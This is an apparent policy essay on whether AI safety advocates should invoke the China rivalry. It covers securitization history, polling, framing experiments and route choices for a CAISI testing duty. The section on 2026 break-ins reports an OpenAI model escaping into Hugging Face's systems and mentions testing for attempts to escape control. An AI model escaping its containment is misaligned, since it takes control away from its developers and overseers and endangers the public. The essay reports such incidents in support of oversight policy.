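In 1990 Daniel Deudney, then a fellow at Princeton, argued against treating environmental damage as a national security problem. In a shorter version published in 1991, he acknowledged that the security argument was already bringing in money. Congress had just adopted a $200 million proposal by Sam Nunn, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, to use military facilities for environmental monitoring.

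Deudney objected that pollution and military attack have very little in common. Polluters, unlike enemies, cause harm as a side effect of something else, and they often live in the same country as their victims. Military organizations are secretive and centralized, but protecting the environment requires changes by farmers, builders and almost everyone else. Deudney also doubted that campaigners could control the emotions they appealed to. People who think of pollution as a foreign threat may resent other countries' pollution more than their own. They also lose patience once a crisis drags on, and "crash" solutions are often bad.

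This objection applies to some AI safety clauses much more than others. Stealing a model's weights is deliberate, and the thief may work for a foreign government, so a security agency can sensibly handle the problem. A model that deceives its developer is more like pollution, because an American company causes the danger unintentionally. The government's sudden restriction of Anthropic's models in June 2026 also resembled a crash solution.

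Jessica Tuchman Mathews took the other side of the debate, arguing in her essay "Redefining Security" that national security should include environmental threats. Her side had some lasting influence. *Reading Old Magazines* (2009), published by the defense think tank CNAS, traces the framework for CNAS's natural resources program to that period's writing on environmental security.

But environmental campaigners also succeeded without calling the problem a security issue. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Greening of National Security?* describes Marc Levy's view that the United States responded well to ozone depletion in the late 1980s partly because people saw it as a public health and chemical hazard. Levy thought that warning of a security threat could draw attention to the costs of acting and so make action harder. Ozone is a single case, though, and the availability of substitute chemicals may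 have mattered more than how people described the problem.

In *Should HIV/AIDS be securitized?*, Elbe (2006) found a dilemma in describing AIDS as a security threat. Doing so could raise awareness and bring in resources, but it could also shift the response from civil society to military and intelligence organizations, which have the power to override the civil liberties of people with HIV. Governments might also treat their soldiers and elites first, because those groups matter most to security. Elbe concluded that securitization theory couldn't resolve the dilemma, but that people who knew about the dangers could at least reduce them.

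The warning about soldiers has a close parallel in AI. The fiscal 2026 NDAA requires the Pentagon to assess the major AI systems it uses, but no federal law requires anyone to assess the models the public uses. Whether fear of China or committee jurisdiction explains this gap, advocates who rely on the defense bill will tend to get protection for the military first.

### Does talking about a race help cause one?

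Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, warned that both a real race and talk of one could raise the risk of conflict and encourage developers to cut corners on safety. They suggested looking for ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation.

By 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh was calling the story of a race with China a dangerous fiction. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes his conclusion that "US-associated actors" had created and promoted almost all of the story that China was racing to build superintelligence and dominate the world with it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) adds that the real race is mostly among American companies, and that many people who promote the story benefit from it through investments or looser rules.

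There is reasonable evidence that China's government isn't racing to build artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. According to Transformer, whose article draws on a paper its reporter wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, China's main plan for AI mentions neither. Beijing also hasn't made a concerted effort to centralize the country's computing power, which a state program to build such a system would probably require. But the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build general intelligence, and in its latest five-year plan, China says it will "explore development paths" toward it. A government that intended to race might also keep quiet about it.

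*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that even if China isn't racing now, it may feel compelled to start if Americans keep saying that it is. Sacks heard a version of this concern at a conference in Shanghai in 2025, just as the White House released its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant said that the plan's first line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for guardrails. This is one secondhand remark about a presidential plan, and testimony by an American nonprofit would have much less effect in Beijing.

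Advocates who use the China argument can reply that the rivalry exists whether or not they mention it, and that much of what they say, for example about chip smuggling, is true. The critics' evidence mainly undermines the claim that China is racing to superintelligence, and a clause on securing model weights doesn't depend on that claim. "Foreign spies may steal this model" is therefore much easier to defend than "we must get there first", but legislators may hear the second claim when an advocate makes only the first.

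### When opponents use the same argument

California's SB 1047 would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. Transformer reports that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the AI Action Plan, and cited the rivalry to argue for faster data center construction and looser copyright rules. Advertisements for the federal moratorium on state laws also appealed to the rivalry with China, according to Lawfare.

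*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the idea of an arms race has led the United States to sacrifice regulation at home. It cites a Senate hearing in May 2025 at which Ted Cruz said America had to beat China and Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". But they disagreed about the AI Safety Institute, which Cantwell had tried to make permanent over Cruz's opposition.

The Biden administration's chip controls show how a later administration can use the rival threat to justify undoing policies that safety advocates supported. Transformer names Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford, among the officials behind the controls. Officials justified them partly by the danger of China reaching artificial general intelligence first. When Trump took office, his advisers still argued that the US was in a race with China, but they reversed much of the policy.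 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said that DeepSeek's success showed Trump had been right to rescind Biden's AI order, which had "hamstrung" American companies.

But industry didn't need safety advocates to give it the idea of invoking China. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting facial recognition would cause American companies to fall behind Chinese ones. If safety groups stopped mentioning China, their opponents would still mention it, and nobody would be answering them on national security grounds. Senator Budd, for example, used the rivalry to defend CAISI's public reports.

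Americans for Responsible Innovation argues for chip controls on military grounds and for state AI laws on domestic grounds. This seems sensible, since chip controls are aimed at a rival and transparency laws mostly aren't. An opponent could still quote the group's warnings about China in a debate over state laws, so the group needs to be ready to explain why publishing a safety report wouldn't help Beijing.

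### What persuades voters

Most Americans choose safety when pollsters make them choose. Gallup posed the choice in a 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which promotes American competitiveness. Balara (2025) reported a Fox News survey whose question named China. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* described a Change Research survey that asked directly about giving up the lead. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) and Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reported surveys that asked only how much leadership matters.

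| Survey | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025, US adults | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible? | 80% keep the rules; 9% go fast |
| Balara, December 2025, registered voters | Develop AI carefully, or advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China? | About 80% carefully; 20% rapidly |
| Swartz, April 2026, 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules, even if China might take the lead? | A majority for stricter rules |
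| RAND, spring 2025, 2,000 adults | How important is US leadership in AI, from 0 to 10? | 72% gave it at least 6 |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026, 3,488 adults | How important is it that the US leads in AI? | 43% extremely or very; 22% not too or not at all |

Mentioning China seems to make little difference to people's preference for care, although Gallup and Fox News asked different groups different questions. RAND concluded that the public shares the administration's competitive outlook, but it didn't ask whether people would give anything up for leadership. Swartz found that most voters want both leadership and rules, and choose rules if they can't have both.

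Pew's results suggest that the rival argument would help most with Republicans and older people. Pew found that 54 percent of Republicans consider American leadership extremely or very important, compared with 34 percent of Democrats. The figure was 56 percent among people aged 65 and over and 26 percent among those under 30.

Experiments, unlike polls, can show whether an argument changes people's minds. For GovAI's 2019 report *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe told all their respondents that an AI arms race was beginning, then gave some of them, chosen at random, a short news article. An article urging the United States to stay ahead of China did little to change people's views. One that quoted Elon Musk on the risk of a catastrophic war reduced agreement with more military AI spending by 27 percent. Another that mentioned the same risk, but quoted Stephen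 Hawking on using AI for the good of all people, had no clear effect.

The experiment is old, and its questions covered military spending and cooperation with China, not domestic safety rules. All participants had read about an arms race, so the experiment can't measure the effect of arms-race language itself. But its results don't support the idea that an appeal to stay ahead is especially persuasive.

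Climate researchers have tested security language more directly. Singh and Swanson (2017), in *How issue frames shape beliefs about the importance of climate change policy*, divided 1,053 online participants among a control group and six groups that read a paragraph about climate change. The paragraph stressed national security, human rights or the environment, with or without an official source. No version raised the importance of climate policy among participants overall. Republicans who saw a version with its source rated the policy's importance about 1.5 to 2 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 10, than Republicans in the control group. The security version cited the Department of Defense, but even that source doesn't seem to have reassured them.

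*Communicating the health implications of global environmental change* (Chan, Koh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 54 studies of messages that present environmental problems as health problems. Health messages usually increased support for environmental policies more than economic or environmental messages did. The few comparisons with national security messages found no difference in hope, or in people's intentions to change their habits or campaign. None of those comparisons measured policy support, the outcome most relevant to an advocate. Only 8 of the 44 randomized trials met at least three of the review's five quality standards.

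In *Positive, global, and health or environment framing bolsters public support*, Dasandi, Graham and colleagues tested climate messages on 7,500 adults in five countries and found that describing an opportunity worked better than describing a threat. For AI, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them, and messages about existential risk had the least. Safety advocates who want to replace their usual message may therefore have better options than the threat from China. However, none of these experiments showed people the same AI testing bill with and without a China rationale.

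### Why public opinion doesn't decide votes in Congress

Legislators may respond to these arguments quite differently from voters. Only one of the 54 studies that Chan and colleagues reviewed had politicians as its subjects. Voters who prefer careful development may never vote on that basis, while a committee chair who wants a stronger military can decide whether a clause gets into the NDAA.

*The AI Safety Majority*, a 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters by the advocacy group AI Policy Institute, found that only 16 percent would bar states from regulating AI. Half would let states act until Congress does, and another 20 percent would let them set their own rules indefinitely. Republican leaders and the White House have still tried repeatedly to preempt state laws. According to Transformer, the political fund Leading the Future had raised over $100 million to support candidates who favor the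 industry's agenda.

Washington and the public may also increasingly disagree about China itself. *China hawks are losing the public opinion battle*, a commentary in Responsible Statecraft, an outlet critical of confrontation with Beijing, cites Gallup figures showing that China's favorability among Americans rose 19 points between 2023 and 2026. Most Americans still view the country unfavorably. Third Way, a center-left think tank, advised in May 2026 that voters want to compete with China but also to work with it where interests align.

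An advocate probably doesn't need the rival threat to win over the public, but may still need it to get a meeting with a defense committee. Domestic arguments can also win votes from both parties, since opponents in both parties relied mostly on them to defeat the moratorium on state laws. But that defeat protected existing laws, and a new duty on developers would probably be harder to pass.

### The break-ins of 2026

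The break-ins that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in the summer of 2026 were a useful test because they frightened people without involving a foreign enemy. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in late July and August whose members gave running reactions to messages about AI.

In July the message cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In August the researchers replaced the warnings with an account of the OpenAI model's escape into Hugging Face's systems. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risk, which had seemed like conjecture to the July groups, seemed real to them.

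The result probably overstates the effect of the incident alone, because the researchers also changed other parts of the message, and focus groups are small and unrepresentative. If most participants hadn't heard about the break-in, it can't have changed public opinion much without someone to explain it. But a domestic accident seems to have persuaded conservatives, the group that advocates most hope to reach by talking about China. They still disliked "more regulation" as an idea but accepted specific measures such as incident reports.

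In Congress, neither the FRONTIER Act nor Representative Subramanyam's containment rule, which the break-ins prompted, had become law by early December. The chip bills moved faster after the November controversy over Nvidia's chief executive. But they already had leaders' support and a larger bill they could be attached to, while the containment rule was new and had no such bill, so the difference in speed doesn't prove that a foreign threat is more effective than an accident at getting laws passed. An advocate who expects more accidents should have a finished text ready for the next one.

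### What if Washington and Beijing agree on guardrails?

A law justified by rivalry could lose support if the rivals start to cooperate. In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing incidents, according to Axios. After meeting Xi Jinping in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America (2026).

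The talks are too vague to have changed much yet, and the administration hasn't given up on competition. Bessent himself wrote earlier in the year that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard.

If the talks succeed, they would weaken the case for some laws and strengthen it for others. A president might want to trade away a chip ban. A duty to report incidents would become more useful, because American officials can't tell Beijing about an accident that no company has reported to them. Testing would also become more useful, since each government would want to know what its own developers' models can do before it promised to limit them. An advocate could prepare by giving a bill a purpose that holds whether or not the talks succeed, such as "to detect loss of control and theft of frontier models", and leaving China out of the operative text.

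Congress seldom repeals a law because relations with a rival have improved, so the more likely danger is neglect. Legislators can stop funding a testing office without voting to abolish it.

Cooperation might also answer a common objection to domestic rules. Some of the conservative men in Engagious' groups worried that nothing would bind China if the United States regulated itself, and most of them supported a binding international agreement. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an experiment in seven countries, found that people on average prefer international rules to national ones.

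### Choosing a route for a testing duty

Suppose an advocate wants every frontier developer to let CAISI test its models before release for dangerous abilities and for attempts to escape control. This requirement could go into a defense bill, a separate federal bill or a state law.

An argument from China helps most when a safety provision is a defense rider. The provision would probably have to become a condition for selling to the Pentagon, so that the armed services committees could approve it themselves. The condition could still reach commercial models if it copied the broad wording of Senator Gillibrand's June bill. But a developer could avoid it by refusing military work, and the results would probably stay secret. The Senate committee finished its fiscal 2027 bill on June 10, so advocates would need to get a draft to the staff writing the next one by the spring of 2027.

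A separate bill could cover every developer, and its sponsors could defend it openly in hearings. Democratic control of both chambers from January might help, but the bill would usually need 60 votes in the Senate. Trump's June order also expressly rejected mandatory licensing. A state could act sooner, although California's governor vetoed SB 1047. State testers would lack the classified knowledge to judge some weapons risks, and Congress could override the law.

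Invented figures can show how these considerations interact. Let a complete, well-run testing duty be worth 100 points.

| Route | Chance of becoming law | Value if it does | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense rider | 30% | 25 | 7.5 |
| Separate federal bill | 5% | 90 | 4.5 |
| State law | 25% | 50 | 12.5 |

On these numbers, the weak rider is a better bet than the strong federal bill unless the bill's chance of passing rises above about 8 percent. But if the rider includes a preemption clause that cancels existing state rules worth 40 points, passing it would leave the public 15 points worse off than if it failed, and its expected value would fall to minus 4.5. The figures leave out the possibility that Congress would pass a weak law and then believe it had dealt with the problem, which would count further against the rider.

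An advocate can try all three, and the order may matter. Many companies want a single federal standard, so an advocate who gets a state law first has something to trade for a stronger federal one. The FRONTIER Act, which pairs audits with preemption, is a bargain of this kind.

### Drafting protections, and when to withdraw support

An advocate who does use the China argument can try to limit the damage through the text. Some protections have reasonable substitutes.

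| Protection | What to ask for | What might be acceptable instead |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory wording | The agency "shall" test by a fixed date | A voluntary trial that becomes mandatory on a fixed date |
| Civilian agency | CAISI runs the tests, with help from the NSA on classified questions | The NSA runs them and must give CAISI the results |
| Publication by default | Methods and results are public unless an official gives written reasons to withhold them | A yearly public count of tests and failures |
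| Funding | Fees on the largest developers, or an actual appropriation | A set share of the agency's existing budget |
| No preemption | A sentence that leaves state laws in force | Preemption that starts only once equivalent federal duties apply |

Mandatory wording and the protection of state law matter most. An agency can ignore a clause that isn't mandatory, and a clause that doesn't protect state law can do harm even if the agency ignores it. Funding comes next, because NIST's experience after the CHIPS and Science Act shows that an authorization guarantees little. Civilian control is worth asking for but is probably the easiest to give up. The Atomic Energy Commission was civilian and still put reactors ahead of safety, and the NSA has hacking expertise that CAISI lacks. If the Pentagon or the NSA gets the job, publication becomes more important, since outsiders would otherwise have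 no way to check the work.

These terms belong in the statute itself, because officials can rewrite a contract, as they did Intel's.

An advocacy coalition should decide before negotiations begin which losses would end its support. It could reasonably withdraw if the bill cancels stronger state protections before a federal replacement is working, or if it bars a civilian agency from testing. If negotiators only make the duty optional and leave state law alone, the clause does almost no good but little harm, so the coalition could stop praising the bill without campaigning against it.

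A threat to withdraw support is much weaker against a defense rider than against a separate bill. The sponsors of an AI safety bill need safety groups' support, but the NDAA can pass without it. The coalition's influence therefore depends on a member of Congress willing to remove the clause while the two chambers are still negotiating. Once the conference report is final, few members would reject the entire defense bill over a clause on AI testing.
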